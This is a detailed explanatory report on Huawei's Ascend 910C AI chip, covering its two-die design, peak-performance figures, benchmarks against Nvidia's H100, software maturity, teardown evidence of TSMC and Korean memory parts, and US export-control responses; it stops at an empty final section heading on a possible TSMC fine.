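# Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chip: performance, yields and foreign parts

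## What the Ascend 910C is and how it is built

The Ascend 910C is a chip for training and running AI models. It was designed by HiSilicon, the chip-design arm of the Chinese technology company Huawei, which sold it as its flagship AI chip in 2024 and 2025. Each 910C contains two large processors and eight stacks of memory, and on paper it performs between 750 and 800 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. US export controls restrict what Nvidia, the American market leader, may sell in China, so Chinese buyers are looking for a domestic substitute. The 910C's speed and the number Huawei can make therefore affect how much AI computing China can supply for itself.

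### Basic terms

An AI accelerator is a chip that specialises in matrix arithmetic. A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, and running it means multiplying those tables by other numbers and adding up the results, billions of times for each word of output. An accelerator does this faster than an ordinary processor because it has circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Nvidia calls its accelerators graphics processing units (GPUs) because they grew out of graphics chips, while Huawei calls its own neural processing units (NPUs).

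Chip factories make many copies of a circuit on a silicon disc, called a wafer, and then cut it into pieces called dies. The manufacturer mounts one or more dies in a package with memory and wiring, and customers buy the package. Here, "unit" means one package. The difference between a die and a unit matters for the 910C because every unit needs two working compute dies.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in the package beside the compute die and stores the model's numbers. Memory makers stack several memory dies and give each stack about a thousand parallel data wires, so it can transfer a lot of data at once. HBM2E is an older generation of HBM.

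Chipmakers state speed in TFLOPS, or trillions of arithmetic operations a second. A thousand TFLOPS make one PFLOPS. The peak figure is the speed the chip would reach if its arithmetic circuits never had to wait for data, but in practice they do. The peak also depends on the number format, because a chip usually does twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. FP16 and BF16 both store a number in 16 bits, but BF16 covers a wider range with less precision. FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format, while INT8 stores whole numbers from −128 to 127 and uses a separate scale factor to map them to the range a model needs.

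### From the Ascend 910 to the 910C

Huawei launched the original Ascend 910 in 2019. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, produced it on a 7 nm process. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counted five models in a 2024 analysis, the fastest of which reached 320 TFLOPS at FP16, roughly matching Nvidia's 2020 A100 on paper. The models had 30 to 32 active AI cores, the repeated blocks that do the arithmetic. Each core had one matrix unit, which multiplies blocks of numbers, and one vector unit, which handles the element-by-element steps between those multiplications.

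The US Commerce Department ended this arrangement in 2020 by extending its Foreign Direct Product Rule to Huawei. The rule in effect barred foreign factories from making the company's chips, so TSMC had to stop. Huawei was already on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. TechRadar correctly dates its addition to 2019, four months before the first Ascend chips, while CSET dates it to 2020.

The second generation, the Ascend 910B, first appeared in technical documents in October 2022. Its fastest model reaches 400 TFLOPS, 80 more than the 910, with fewer active cores (between 20 and 25). CSET attributes 40 TFLOPS of the gain to a faster clock, 20 to a second vector unit in each core, and 20 to a change in how Huawei calculates peak performance. Huawei counted only the matrix units for the 910, but both matrix and vector units for the 910B. By the newer method, the 910 would have had a peak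 of 340 TFLOPS. This change also matters for the 910C.

CSET had two explanations for the missing cores and could not decide between them. One was that the die still had 32 cores, but SMIC, the Chinese contract chipmaker that CSET believed was producing it, left so many defects that Huawei could switch on only 20 to 25. The other was that Huawei had designed a smaller die with fewer cores to get more dies from each wafer. The original compute die measured about 456 square millimetres. Removing six cores would shrink it to about 422 and raise the number of dies per wafer from 120 to 131. The actual reduction in area is harder to know because Huawei also enlarged the L2 cache, the die's main on-chip memory, from 32 MB to 192 MB, which takes up more space.

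The same analysis found documents for an earlier "910C". They first listed 50 cores for its top model, about twice as many as the 910B, but later versions listed 24, the same as a 910B. CSET suspected that manufacturing problems caused the change. The 910C that Huawei later sold uses two dies and has 48 or 50 cores, depending on the source. CSET did not establish whether the withdrawn 50-core version also used two dies.

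TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) describes the Ascend 910C that Huawei sells today as two 910B chips in one advanced package, and dates the start of mass production to the first quarter of 2025. The published specifications of each half closely match those of a 910B, including the 192 MB of L2 cache, but this does not prove that the silicon is identical.

### Inside the package

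*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Huawei and the Chinese AI company SiliconFlow, gives the fullest official description of the 910C. It mainly covers CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 of the chips in one fast network. The 910C package holds two identical compute dies and eight memory stacks. Each die has 24 matrix cores and 48 vector cores, the same one-to-two ratio as in the 910B.

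The matrix and vector cores have separate working memories. Each matrix core has a 512 KB first-level cache and each vector core has a 192 KB buffer, according to *AMLA* (2025), a paper on speeding up one step of language models on this hardware. When a vector core has to process a matrix core's output, the data must pass through the L2 cache or the HBM. Programmers therefore have to plan these transfers by hand and try to overlap them with arithmetic so that neither kind of core sits idle.

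The chip computes in FP16, BF16 and INT8 but has no FP8 circuits. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in his keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025) that the next generation, the Ascend 950, would add FP8. Zuo and colleagues argue that INT8 is about as efficient as native FP8 would be, but to run DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese language model, they first had to convert its most demanding calculations to INT8. They searched for scale factors that kept each result close to the original and left the more sensitive steps in higher precision.

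How the two dies connect is less clear. The paper mentions an "on-package interconnect", and its first version gives the link a capacity of 540 GB/s. Each die reads its own memory about three times as fast. The package's external network ports are also faster than the link, at roughly 0.8 TB/s, a figure inferred from Xu's statement that the Ascend 950's 2 TB/s is 2.5 times the 910C's. In software, the two dies behave much like separate chips. For the answer-writing stage of their tests, Zuo and colleagues spread DeepSeek-R1 over 160 packages and treated them as 320 dies, each holding one of the model's "experts", the sub-networks that share its work.

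According to an early outside account of the packaging, each die sits with its share of the memory on its own interposer, a slab of silicon with very fine wiring, and the two interposers communicate through the organic substrate, the coarser resin board beneath them. This is plausible but unconfirmed, and Huawei's paper mentions neither interposers nor a substrate. A link of 540 GB/s would fit the account, since one large interposer under both dies should allow a much faster connection, but Huawei could have settled for a slow link for other reasons.

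### Why sources give 752, 780 or 800 TFLOPS

The lowest of the three figures follows from a table in Huawei's own paper. When the system reads prompts in its default configuration, each package processes 5,655 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, which the table also expresses as 3.76 tokens a second per TFLOPS. Dividing the first number by the second gives the peak that the engineers assumed:

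5,655 ÷ 3.76 ≈ 1,504 TFLOPS at INT8

If INT8 runs at twice the rate of FP16, the chip's 16-bit peak is half its INT8 peak, or 752 TFLOPS. The paper's tests of single operations support this ratio, listing one die's peak as 752 TFLOPS at INT8 and 376 at FP16 or BF16.

A peak of this kind is the product of a few design numbers:

peak = dies × matrix cores per die × multiply-adds per core per cycle × 2 × clock speed

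In earlier Ascend chips, a matrix core multiplies two 16-by-16 blocks of numbers in each clock cycle, which takes 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 multiply-adds. Each multiply-add counts as two operations. If the 910C's cores do the same, the package performs 2 × 24 × 4,096 × 2 = 393,216 operations per cycle and needs a clock of about 1.9 GHz to reach 752 TFLOPS.

That is a little faster than the recorded clocks of related chips, probably because Huawei changed how it calculates peak performance. CSET reproduced the 910B's official peaks using 8,704 operations per core per cycle, of which 8,192 come from the matrix unit and 512 from the two vector units. At 1.8 GHz, the clock of some 910B models, 48 such cores would deliver exactly 752 TFLOPS. On this reading, the matrix units supply only about 708 of them. Huawei seems to have kept this method, since Lockwood, whose online notes catalogue the Ascend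 line, points out that its published peaks for the Ascend 950PR also combine the two kinds of unit. A fair comparison between the 910C and a chip whose maker counts only matrix units would exclude the other 44 TFLOPS.

The 800 TFLOPS figure appears in press accounts, such as one from Tom's Hardware, and fits a version of the chip with slightly more working cores. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of scientific computing on these chips from Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, lists 25 matrix cores per die and 378.9 TFLOPS per die from the matrix units alone. Those numbers imply a clock speed of 1.85 GHz. Adding the vector units as CSET does brings the package to about 805 TFLOPS.

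| Matrix cores per package | Clock | Units counted | Peak at FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1.91 GHz | matrix only | 752 TFLOPS |
| 48 | 1.80 GHz | matrix and vector | 752 TFLOPS |
| 50 | 1.85 GHz | matrix only | 758 TFLOPS |
| 50 | 1.85 GHz | matrix and vector | 805 TFLOPS |

Huawei may sell both versions, or may have revised the specification. It seems to have made a similar change before, since CSET believed that the top 910B model went from 25 active cores to 24.

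The 780 figure probably comes from dividing a round total by the number of chips. Xu credited the full 384-chip system with "up to 300 PFLOPS", which is 781 TFLOPS per chip. The exact total would be about 289 PFLOPS with the 48-core version and 309 with the 50-core one, so 300 could be a rounding of either. The three figures differ by about 6 percent, and none of them was measured. The right figure for the chip in Huawei's own published tests is 752.

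Some early press descriptions gave the 910C a single compute die and 320 TFLOPS, both of which are wrong for the chip Huawei sells. The 320 figure is the peak of the fastest Ascend 910 from 2019, and the names are easy to confuse. The first generation included models called "Ascend 910 A" and "Ascend 910 B", the second of which is not the same chip as the later "Ascend 910B", and parts of Huawei's CloudMatrix paper call the 910C "Ascend 910".

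### Memory capacity and bandwidth

The memory figures are easier to reconstruct, and sources agree on them: 128 GB in total, with a bandwidth of 3.2 TB/s. An HBM2E stack has 1,024 data wires, and at the standard's 3.2 gigabits a second on each wire it delivers about 410 GB/s. Huawei's documents for the 910B work out slightly lower, at 400 GB/s for each of four 16 GB stacks. The 910C has eight stacks:

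8 × 16 GB = 128 GB

8 × 0.4 TB/s = 3.2 TB/s

Ordinary HBM2E is therefore enough to explain the memory figures Huawei reports, although the calculation cannot identify the supplier. Those totals are split between the package's two dies. *AMLA* lists 64 GB and 1.6 TB/s for each die, so a program running on one die can use only half the advertised memory at full speed, and data from the other half must cross the much slower link between the dies.

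By late 2026 the Ascend 950 had succeeded the 910C in Huawei's range, but the older chip was still in demand. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August 2026 that buyers had taken all the available supply.

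## How it performs against Nvidia's H100

Most comparisons set the 910C against the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. On paper the two chips are fairly close:

| | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak | 752–800 TFLOPS | 989 TFLOPS |
| 8-bit peak | 1,504–1,600 TFLOPS (INT8) | 1,979 TFLOPS (FP8 or INT8) |
| Memory | 128 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
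| Power | no confirmed figure | 700 W |
| Process | 7 nm class | 5 nm class (TSMC 4N) |

The H100's 16-bit peak and power figures come from *Otus Supercomputer* (2025), which describes a German university's machine. That machine uses a 94 GB variant of the H100, so the memory figures above are for the 80 GB H800 instead. They come from *SMC-AI* (2026), a study that ran an atomic simulation on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. Nvidia made the H800 for China, with the same memory as the H100 but slower links between chips.

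The 910C has 76 to 81 percent of the H100's peak 16-bit throughput, about 95 percent of its memory bandwidth and 60 percent more memory. The throughput comparison may overstate the 910C's speed, because Nvidia's 989 TFLOPS counts only matrix units. If Huawei's 752 includes vector units, the 910C's matrix units alone reach about 708, or 72 percent of the H100's figure.

The gap is wider for the vector units. Xue and colleagues list 11.8 TFLOPS of 32-bit vector arithmetic for each 910C die, or 23.6 for the package. The H100's general-purpose cores reach 66.9 TFLOPS.

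### The H100-equivalent

To add up the output of different chips, analysts convert each one into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research institute, does this with "total processing power", a measure from US export rules that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operand. For the 910C at 752 TFLOPS the sum is:

(752 × 16) ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 0.76

A thousand 910Cs count as about 760 H100s, or 810 if the 910C's peak is 800 TFLOPS. The conversion leaves out memory, networking, software and the kind of work the chips do. Epoch AI thinks the real performance of Huawei's chips is probably lower than their H100-equivalent figures, because Huawei's software is less mature.

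### The reported "60 percent"

The best-known performance figure for the 910C is 60% of the H100's performance on inference, the running of a finished model, but it is poorly documented. It spread through an early 2025 Tom's Hardware article, *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100*, which credits it to researchers at DeepSeek. The only person the article names is Yuchen Jin, whom it presents as a member of DeepSeek. Jin was publicly known as a co-founder of Hyperbolic, an American cloud company, so the figure may have reached the press through someone outside DeepSeek.

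CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from a Washington think tank, soon repeated the figure with the word "reportedly". Neither account gives the model, the prompt length, the number format, the software used with the Nvidia chip or how many requests each chip handled at once. It is also unclear whether the test used a whole 910C or one of its two dies.

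Such settings can change a result severalfold. In Huawei's own tests, a 910C produced 538 tokens a second when each user had to receive a new token every 15 milliseconds, and 1,943 when the limit was raised to 50 milliseconds. Tom's Hardware also reported that hand-tuned code could improve on the 60 percent figure, which suggests that the figure reflected the software of the time as much as the chip itself.

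DeepSeek's reported assessment of Ascend chips was worse for training. CSIS wrote that the company found them unattractive for that purpose, and Jin called long-term training reliability a critical weakness of Chinese processors. Training keeps thousands of chips in step for weeks, and a fault in one can stop the rest, whereas an inference service can send a request to another machine if one fails.

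### Huawei's test with DeepSeek-R1

The most complete published benchmark is in the CloudMatrix paper by Zuo and colleagues. They ran the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 in INT8 on 256 chips, with 96 for prefill (reading the prompt) and 160 for decode (writing the answer). They compared the results with published figures for H100s running SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models.

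| Stage | Chip | Tokens/s per chip | Tokens/s per TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 910C | 5,655 | 3.76 |
| Prefill | H100 | 6,288 | 3.18 |
| Prefill, perfect balance assumed | 910C | 6,688 | 4.45 |
| Prefill, perfect balance assumed | H100 | 7,417 | 3.75 |
| Decode | 910C | 1,943 | 1.29 |
| Decode | H100 | 2,172 | 1.10 |

In both stages, the 910C reached about 90 percent of the H100's speed. The conversion to INT8 seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly. Across 16 benchmarks, the converted model never scored more than 0.73 points below DeepSeek's official service, and on some it scored higher.

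The prefill speed of 6,688 tokens a second in the paper's abstract is a projection that assumes every chip gets an equal share of the work. DeepSeek-R1 sends each token to a few of its experts, which sit on different chips. Some experts receive more tokens than others, so their chips take longer and the rest wait. With this imbalance, the measured speed was 5,655 tokens a second.

Huawei and its partner SiliconFlow tuned and measured their own system, but took the Nvidia results from other people's publications. The comparison depends heavily on which results are used. DeepSeek had released two sets of figures for the H800. In a profiling run, the H800 processed 7,839 tokens a second in prefill, which puts the 910C at 72 percent of that speed. In DeepSeek's live service, the H800 processed 4,026, excluding text that the system had already processed and stored. The 910C looks 40 percent faster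 than that, but a live service has to cope with uneven traffic, unlike a benchmark.

The decode runs also used different batch sizes, meaning the number of requests a chip handles together. The 910C took 96 and the H100 took 128. A larger batch spreads the cost of reading the model's weights over more requests, but each user waits longer for the next token. The 910C's result follows directly from its batch size and its 49.4-millisecond interval between tokens:

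96 ÷ 0.0494 s ≈ 1,943 tokens/s

The H100's interval was about 55.6 milliseconds, which would have missed the 50-millisecond limit Huawei set for itself. Holding the H100 to that limit would probably have required a smaller batch and narrowed its lead. Both sides also based their results on the assumption that 70 percent of guesses would be right in multi-token prediction, in which the model guesses an extra token at each step and then checks it.

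Zuo and colleagues put more weight on efficiency per TFLOPS, where the 910C leads by 17 or 18 percent. This is the same speed measurement divided by each chip's peak, so a chip with 90 percent of the H100's speed and 76 percent of its peak comes out 18 percent ahead. If the peak figures are right, the lead is real and suggests that Huawei's engineers used their hardware well, though the 910C is still slower than the H100.

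Arithmetic may also be the wrong measure for decode, because speed is often limited by memory bandwidth. The chip has to reread the model's weights and its stored record of the conversation at every step. The 910C produced about 607 tokens a second per TB/s of bandwidth, 6 percent fewer than the H100's roughly 648.

### Why one chip can score 60, 76 and 90 percent

The 76 percent compares theoretical peaks, while the other two figures are reported speeds on particular tasks. A chip's speed on a task that depends on arithmetic is its peak multiplied by the share of that peak it manages to use, so:

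relative speed = ratio of peaks × ratio of utilisation

The 910C's peak speed is 0.76 times the H100's, so the 90 percent result means it used its arithmetic units about 1.18 times as efficiently as the H100 did. The 60 percent result would mean 0.79 times as efficiently. Both are plausible. Huawei's engineers had rewritten much of the software for one model, whereas the DeepSeek test came earlier and may have used less optimized code. The network was probably different too.

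I would therefore not average the three numbers. For a buyer with Huawei's engineers and a CloudMatrix system, the 90 percent figure is a fair guide to performance when serving DeepSeek-R1, but it is closer to an upper bound for anyone else.

### CloudMatrix 384: more chips and a faster network

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system fills 16 racks, 12 with processors and four with network switches. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 newer Blackwell chips. Each 910C has about a third of a Blackwell chip's performance, but Huawei's system has more than five times as many chips. It delivers about 300 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision, nearly double the Nvidia rack's total, and has 3.6 times the memory capacity and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth.

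Adding chips only helps if they can exchange data quickly. DeepSeek-R1 sends each token to eight of 256 experts at every expert layer, so chips constantly exchange small packets of work. Nvidia's rack gives each chip 900 GB/s in each direction, but traffic leaving the rack drops to 100 GB/s, according to Epoch AI. Huawei provides 400 GB/s to any of the 384 chips. Zuo and colleagues report that moving data between servers instead of within one reduces bandwidth by less than 3 percent and adds less than a microsecond of delay.

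Engineers commonly split a batch in two so that one half computes while the other communicates. SGLang's developers reported a 35 percent gain from this on H100s. In the CloudMatrix engineers' tests, it raised decode speed by only 6 to 9 percent, which they attribute to having less communication time to hide behind computation. The 90 percent result therefore reflects both the chip and its network, and a 910C in an ordinary cluster would probably do worse on the same model.

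Huawei pays for this design in electricity. Patel and colleagues put the system's power at 4.1 times that of the GB200 NVL72, or about 2.5 times as much for each unit of computing. Dividing by the number of chips gives a rough comparison per processor:

4.1 × 72 ÷ 384 ≈ 0.77

Including its share of the switches, optical links and other equipment, each 910C draws about 77 percent as much power as a Blackwell chip measured the same way, and does a third as much arithmetic. This figure is a poor guide to the 910C's own power use, because the optical equipment is a large part of the system. CloudMatrix uses 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip. Nvidia announced a similar 256-chip system for the H100 in 2022 but never put it into production. Patel and colleagues attribute that decision to cost, power use and the unreliability of so many transceivers.

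They argue that power matters less in China, which has been adding generating capacity quickly and has a greater shortage of advanced chips than of electricity. Epoch AI agrees that large systems are Huawei's strongest area, but finds too few results from production use to conclude that these systems make up for the weaker chips.

### Software and training

Nvidia's customers write for CUDA, a programming platform with many years of ready-made code. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, translates programs from common tools such as PyTorch into instructions for Ascend chips. Zuo and colleagues describe this as almost effortless, but in a September 2024 Financial Times report cited by CSIS, Huawei's own employees called the software "difficult and unstable to use" and said it often crashed. Industry sources also told CSIS that DeepSeek had judged CANN to be years away from being a viable alternative.

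According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, and press reports blamed the episode for the model's delay. The account is second-hand and does not specify the 910C, so it is better evidence about Huawei's software and systems in general than about this chip.

James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported a more encouraging result. The Shenzhen government said that a cluster of about 1,000 910Cs had carried out "full-parameter post-training". Post-training adapts an existing model, and "full-parameter" means that the process can change every number in the model, which takes far more memory than adjusting a small part.

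*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical paper from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, appears to cover the same work. The team trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro and measured the share of the chips' peak arithmetic capacity that went into the model's own calculations. The share was 11.67 percent with the open-source recipe and 34.22 percent after extensive tuning. If the team measured against a peak of 752 TFLOPS, that is a rise from about 88 to 257 useful TFLOPS per package.

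In the team's profile of the untuned run, communication between chips took 52 percent of the time. Much of this came from splitting the model's layers across several devices, which the team had to do because each had only 64 GB of memory. The matrix cores were about 95 percent busy while multiplying the experts' weights, so the basic hardware worked well. The operation that took the most computing time, at 17 percent, was the backward pass of DeepSeek's new attention method. The arithmetic units were busy for less than a tenth of that time, and the rest went on moving data and working out where to find it.

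Fixing this took a lot of specialist work. The engineers changed how they divided the model, moved some of the training data structures to the servers' ordinary memory, and used an AI agent to rewrite slow routines. They also merged chains of small operations so intermediate results could stay on the chip, which cut the time for one chain from 1.48 to 0.17 seconds per training step. These gains depend on the model, and much of the work may have to be repeated for a new architecture.

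The size of the cluster is uncertain because "chip" may mean a die rather than a two-die package. In a separate run on the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the team counted 128 "910C NPUs" in eight servers, or 16 per server. A CloudMatrix server holds eight packages, so the team was almost certainly counting dies, which would make 64 packages. If the Shenzhen government counted the same way, its 1,000 chips were about 500 packages.

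That smaller run finished all 800 steps without a numerical failure. It processed at most 0.84 billion tokens (128 sequences per step, each up to 8,192 tokens), while training a large model from scratch takes trillions. The run is good evidence that the 910C can handle post-training, but much weaker evidence that DeepSeek could now complete the kind of run that reportedly failed before.

Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's software ecosystem "mature and well developed" and point to DeepSeek's release of Ascend versions of several of its core programming libraries that September, but Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA. They may disagree partly because they have different users in mind. DeepSeek can write its own low-level code, but most customers need code that already works. Shan and Patel tested the newer Ascend 950PR, so their measurements do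 not settle how well the 910C performs. Independent tests of the 910C against the H100 on the same language model would be more useful than either opinion.

DeepSeek and Huawei have also prioritized the newer chips. *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* (Chow and Chen) reported that the Ascend 950 line supported DeepSeek V4 from the day the model was released, although DeepSeek warned that capacity would be limited until Huawei could ship large 950PR systems in volume.

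### Where the H100 now stands

The H100 is an old chip by Nvidia's standards. Nvidia followed it with the H200, which has the same processor but more and faster memory, and then with the Blackwell generation. The B300, a Blackwell chip, has 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, two and a half times that of the 910C. Its successor, Rubin, has 22 TB/s. Blackwell chips can also calculate in 4-bit formats, which the 910C lacks, so the gap between them and the 910C can be larger for models that tolerate low precision.

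The Ascend 950, Huawei's next generation after the 910C, delivers about 1,000 TFLOPS at FP8, according to Epoch AI. That is half the H100's peak and a third less than the 910C's at INT8. Huawei gave the 950 smaller compute dies, probably to get more working ones from each wafer. But the 950 adds 4-bit formats, and its 950DT version has more memory bandwidth, so it may still be faster on many tasks.

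This helps explain why the 910C could sell out in 2026 even though Huawei had a newer chip. But Liang also reported that domestic chips could not fully replace the H200 for Chinese buyers.

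## What teardowns and trade evidence show about its foreign parts

Huawei designs the 910C in China, but the samples that outside laboratories have opened contain compute dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. The laboratories could identify the manufacturers, but how the parts reached Huawei is harder to document. Most of what is known about that comes from officials, company statements and analysts' estimates.

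### How a teardown identifies a part

A teardown laboratory typically X-rays the package, strips away its covering and photographs the dies. Markings in the silicon often identify the designer, and the circuit layout shows whether two dies share a design. Neither proves which factory made a die, so the laboratory also cuts through the die and measures the cross-section under an electron microscope. The spacing between transistors and between wires differs from one factory's process to another, so the laboratory can identify the maker by comparing its measurements with those of chips from known factories.

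TSMC and SMIC both have "7 nm" processes with different dimensions, so the process name alone does not show which company made a chip. Teardowns can measure those dimensions precisely. According to Tom's Hardware's *SemiAnalysis opens its own chip teardown lab*, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis measured the tightest wire spacing in a Huawei phone processor made by SMIC at 32.5 nanometres, against 36 in a recent Intel chip.

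A laboratory can count the dies in a memory stack, read the manufacturer's markings and match the dies to a known product, which identifies the memory's generation. Epoch AI describes the Samsung memory in Huawei's stockpile as mostly HBM2E in stacks of eight dies. If each die holds 2 GB, each stack holds 16 GB, the same as each stack in the 910C.

### What the laboratories found

TechInsights, a Canadian teardown company, took apart a 910B in 2024 and found a compute die from TSMC. The United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC four years earlier. CSET had believed that SMIC was making the 910B and had suggested that defects at SMIC explained the chip's missing cores, but those defects cannot explain missing cores in a die from TSMC.

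In August 2025, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had received a 910C and completed its first analyses. The main results became public on 3 October in Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TechInsights had found TSMC dies in several 910C samples, along with HBM2E memory from two South Korean manufacturers, Samsung in one sample and SK Hynix in another.

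TechInsights released its detailed analyses only to subscribers, but TSMC's reply supports the finding about the dies. TSMC told Bloomberg that the 910C appeared to be made with the die TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, "not with a more recently manufactured die or more advanced technology". It said it had since stopped making and shipping that chip, and had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020.

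SK Hynix said it had ended all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions. Samsung said it complied with US rules and had no business relationships with the companies those rules cover. Huawei did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, made during a week-long Chinese holiday. Both suppliers' statements are compatible with the teardown, because each supplier could have sold parts to another firm that passed them on.

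In April 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs and that "every single one used TSMC dies". They did not give the number of chips.

As of late 2026, no published teardown appears to have found an SMIC die in a 910C. The best-known later teardowns of SMIC-made chips are of the Kirin 9030, the phone processor that SemiAnalysis measured. TechInsights confirmed in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that SMIC had made the Kirin on its newer N+3 process, but expected low yields if SMIC used that process for large AI dies. This has little bearing on the 910C, a 7 nm chip that SMIC would make on its older N+2 process.

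Other evidence indicates that SMIC makes Ascend dies. Industry sources described SMIC's production to CSIS, and *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) includes dies from both TSMC and SMIC in its estimate of Huawei's shipments. Huawei may therefore have sold many 910Cs that contain SMIC dies and that no laboratory has opened.

A handful of samples cannot settle what share of all 910Cs have foreign dies. Suppose that only half of them did. Three chips picked at random would still all contain TSMC dies one time in eight:

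0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

The samples were probably not random either. TechInsights had at least one by August 2025, when Huawei was still using up its stock of TSMC dies. Patel and Kourabi's team expected that stock to run out by about June 2026, so chips from late 2026 are more likely to contain SMIC dies. Those dies would still depend on foreign technology, because SMIC's factories use American, Dutch and Japanese equipment.

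The teardowns do not show when Huawei bought the parts. Samsung and SK Hynix introduced their HBM2E memory years before the 910C went on sale, and Bloomberg reported that it was unclear when or how Huawei had obtained it.

### How Huawei obtained the TSMC dies

The known route ran through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the bitcoin-mining equipment maker Bitmain. According to the US House Select Committee on China (2026), Sophgo ordered wafers from TSMC as if they were for its own products and diverted them to Huawei. Reuters' *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine* reported that the chip TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B. Sophgo denied any "direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Biden administration adds 16 new companies to Entity List*.

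TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after the 910B teardown and reported the matter to the US government. In November 2024 the United States ordered TSMC to halt shipments of certain advanced chips, and a January 2025 rule added Sophgo and 15 other firms to the Entity List. According to the law firm Thompson Hine, the government's reasons included the risk that these firms would divert goods to Huawei.

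Sophgo may not have been the only intermediary. CSIS refers to "shell companies" in the plural, and in April 2025 Patel and colleagues mentioned a rumour, which they could not verify, that wafers were still reaching Huawei through another firm. In September they wrote that they believed Huawei was also using shell companies to get network switches and data-centre processors from TSMC. If so, Huawei's AI systems depend on TSMC for more than the Ascend dies.

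There are two main counts of the dies. Government officials told Gregory Allen of CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million and that Huawei had all of them. SemiAnalysis put the number at 2.9 million. Bloomberg repeated that figure and the House committee wrote of "millions" of dies, but both cited SemiAnalysis, so neither is an independent check.

The two counts do not necessarily conflict, because "more than 2 million" is a minimum. The officials may have counted only the dies they could trace, while SemiAnalysis estimated the whole supply. Losses could account for some of the difference too, since some dies on every wafer are defective. SemiAnalysis seems to have counted only usable dies. It equated its total with 800,000 single-die 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs:

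800,000 + (2 × 1,050,000) = 2,900,000

That sum does not account for dies lost to defects or during packaging. CSIS did not say whether the officials' figure included defective dies. TSMC is a major source of the 910C's silicon by either count, but the 2.9 million figure is an analyst's estimate, not an official tally.

Patel and colleagues also estimated that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo. The House committee repeats this figure, again citing SemiAnalysis.

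### The Foundry Rule and the warning to users

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, usually called the Foundry Rule. Until then, contract chipmakers had relied heavily on customers' descriptions to judge whether a chip exceeded US performance limits. One official warning sign was a product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors.

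BIS acknowledged that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits. A customer could order a die just below the warning level and have another company package it into a more powerful product. The 910C's assembler, for example, joins two dies and adds the memory after the wafers leave the factory. Contracts could also prevent the chipmaker from examining a customer's design files.

The rule reversed the starting assumption. A chipmaker must now presume that any logic chip made on a 16 or 14 nm process, or a finer one, is a restricted AI chip and needs an export licence for any destination. There are three ways to overcome the presumption:

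- The designer is on a list of approved companies, which began with 33 names, including Nvidia and Apple.
- The designer is based in Taiwan or certain other countries, has no parent in China or another restricted country, and supplies information that the chipmaker reports to BIS.
- An approved manufacturer or packaging company confirms that the finished product's transistor count is low enough.

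These tests rely on things that a chipmaker or packaging company can check, whereas a customer can misstate a chip's performance.

The Foundry Rule's legal basis became uncertain in May 2025, when BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate regulation that had introduced the worldwide licence requirement. In August 2026 the House committee asked BIS to confirm that the Foundry Rule still applied, although the committee believed TSMC and other chipmakers had been following it.

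According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a new regulation in force since 19 November 2026 formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the presumption about advanced chips. It also narrowed the ways that designers BIS has neither approved nor authorised can overcome that presumption. Three days after it took effect, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026) reported that TSMC had suspended deliveries to Chinese chip designers.

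In guidance of 13 May 2025, BIS also warned companies that using an Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D without authorisation could violate US export rules, because the chips had probably been designed or produced in breach of them. Its first announcement referred to use "anywhere in the world", a phrase it soon removed. The underlying rule forbids people to use or trade goods when they know that an export violation has occurred, so it could affect a 910C's buyer as well as its manufacturer.

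### Whether the United States fined TSMC

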